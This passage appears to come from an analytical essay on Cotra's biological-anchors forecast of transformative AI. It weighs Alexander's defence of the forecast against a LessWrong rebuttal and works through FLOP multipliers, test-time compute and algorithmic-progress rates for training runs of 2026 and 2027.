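Crox reduced the requirement 5,000-fold by looking at what AI could do, much as the AI Futures Project does. The 2.5% estimate is rough, and Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. Still, the agreement between his date and current expectations isn't evidence that the original requirement was right.

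Alexander also argues that Cotra's choice of anchors mattered little, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel. A forecast that keeps only the anchor for a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same date. He considers a horizon of seconds ruled out because AI can now do tasks that take people hours. He seems to confuse Cotra's H, which describes feedback during training, with METR's time horizon, which describes what a finished model can do. If training on short-horizon problems produces skills that carry over to long tasks, as some researchers told Cotra it might, H can be seconds even for a model that works for a day. In that case, success on long tasks is not evidence against a short H and may be evidence for it.

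In a rebuttal on LessWrong, one writer objects to the method itself. Multiplying rough guesses often works if they all bear on the answer, and five guesses that are each off by a factor of two typically give a product off by less than a factor of five. The writer's example of an irrelevant guess is in the evolution anchor, where nematode worms supply over 90% of the computation although their nervous systems had little to do with how human intelligence evolved. The writer thinks this is a reason to distrust the other anchors, since the same process produced them. Averaging would reduce random errors in several measurements of one quantity, but Cotra's anchors are competing theories that may all be wrong.

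The objection is a fair warning about the averages, but it matters less for the date because the forecast barely changes without the nematodes. A more serious question is whether the human-brain anchors have the same fault, which depends far more on the multiplier and the horizon than on the evolution anchor.

The rebuttal's other argument is about test-time compute, the extra computation a model uses to reason before it answers. Alexander treats its arrival around 2024 as too small a change to explain the forecast's failure. The author replies that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Progress continued because models reasoned for longer, which the author sees as the kind of new method Yudkowsky had said would upset the forecast. One commenter answers that extended reasoning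 soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

Cotra's formula has no term for test-time compute. It ties the FLOP a model performs per answer to its number of parameters, but test-time compute raises that FLOP without adding parameters. A developer can therefore get more capability from the same training run by using more computation when the model is run. In studies that compare only training FLOP with capability, this gain looks like algorithmic progress. Some of the growth that the forecast missed may therefore have come from more computation during use.

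Yudkowsky comes out ahead in the rebuttal if only the date is judged, since he expected AI much sooner than 2052. Alexander partly agrees. Yudkowsky had reasoned that either deep learning would pay off early or someone would find a better method first, and Alexander says deep learning paid off early. Cotra's forecast still isn't wildly off as a probability, since it gave AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety group Apollo Research, identified one reason the forecast gave early dates so little probability. The model used single values for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices, when it should have used distributions that change over time.

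### Testing the multipliers on a training run of 2026

Kaplan's upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 is 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's requirements assume 2020 methods, so a run of that size must be multiplied by the efficiency gain from six years of algorithmic progress before it can be compared with them. With the multiplier of 1,000, the lifetime anchor's median is 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Algorithmic gain per year | 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms | Relative to the lifetime anchor's median |
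|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 4.8 × 10²⁶ | 0.5 times |
| 1.7-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 times |
| 3-fold | 7.3 × 10²⁸ | 73 times |
| 6-fold | 4.7 × 10³⁰ | 4,700 times |

At threefold a year, the run comes to 7 × 10²⁸, well above the median of 10²⁷ and 7 times the 10²⁸ that Cotra reached after reducing the probability of low requirements. AI has not yet had an effect comparable to the industrial revolution, which is weak evidence against a multiplier of 1,000. On an ordinary bell curve with Cotra's standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, a requirement with a median of 10²⁷ still has about a 35% chance of being above 7 × 10²⁸. The long tail that Cotra added would change this figure somewhat.

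The threefold rate may also be wrong for this purpose, because it describes progress on prediction error, and some of that progress came from better training text or from advantages that grow with scale. At a 1.3-fold rate, the run hasn't reached the median. If the brain runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the anchor and its median are both 100 times higher, which puts the run slightly below the median even at the threefold rate.

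A comparison in physical FLOP avoids the conversion. The run used 100 times the lifetime anchor's 10²⁴ FLOP. If a model from such a run proves transformative once companies have had time to adopt it, the lifetime multiplier with 2026 methods is at most 100. If it doesn't, the multiplier is probably higher, though the developer may instead have trained the model on the wrong things. Neither result would show whether machines' inefficiency comes more from the amount of data they need or from the computation they do on each piece of data, because the lifetime multiplier combines the two.

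The 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues gives another hypothetical test. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 grows 3.6-fold by 2027, and algorithms have improved threefold a year for seven years, the 2027 run is equivalent to about 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is 80 times the lifetime anchor's later median of 10²⁸ and about a thirteenth of the short-horizon median of 10³¹. If transformative AI came from such a run, the short-horizon anchor would have been fairly close, and the medium-horizon anchor, to which Cotra gave the most weight, would have been about 40,000 times too high.

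Errors in F and in the data term could cancel out and leave the total accurate, so each term needs its own check. The data term looks reasonable, or even low. For a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, Cotra's median values give 10¹³ data points, while Chinchilla's ratio gives 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. Training on that many tokens would take 1.1 × 10³¹ FLOP, almost exactly the short-horizon median. The match is partly luck, since Cotra reached the figure with fewer data points, longer horizons and wide uncertainty.

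Cotra's median for F looks too high, at least for the work that models already do well. At five tokens a second, the trillion-parameter model in the worked example performs 10¹³ FLOP per subjective second, a hundredth of the brain's 10¹⁵ and a thousandth of Cotra's median. Cotra thought an F of 10¹¹ or 10¹² was the most plausible way for the lifetime anchor to be right, but still quite unlikely, because engineers would need to have found much more efficient designs than natural selection had.

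If algorithmic progress since 2020 was threefold a year and went entirely into smaller models, it can explain at most a factor of 39 of the thousandfold difference. At least a factor of 26 remains, unless the model reasons at length. If it writes 100 tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer, it performs 10¹⁵ FLOP for each second's worth of answer, and progress since 2020 could explain the whole remaining gap. The running multiplier for 2026 is therefore about 0.01 on tasks that the model does as well as a person without extra reasoning, and about 1 on tasks where it needs 100 reasoning tokens per answer token. The multiplier is still unknown for tasks that no model can yet do.
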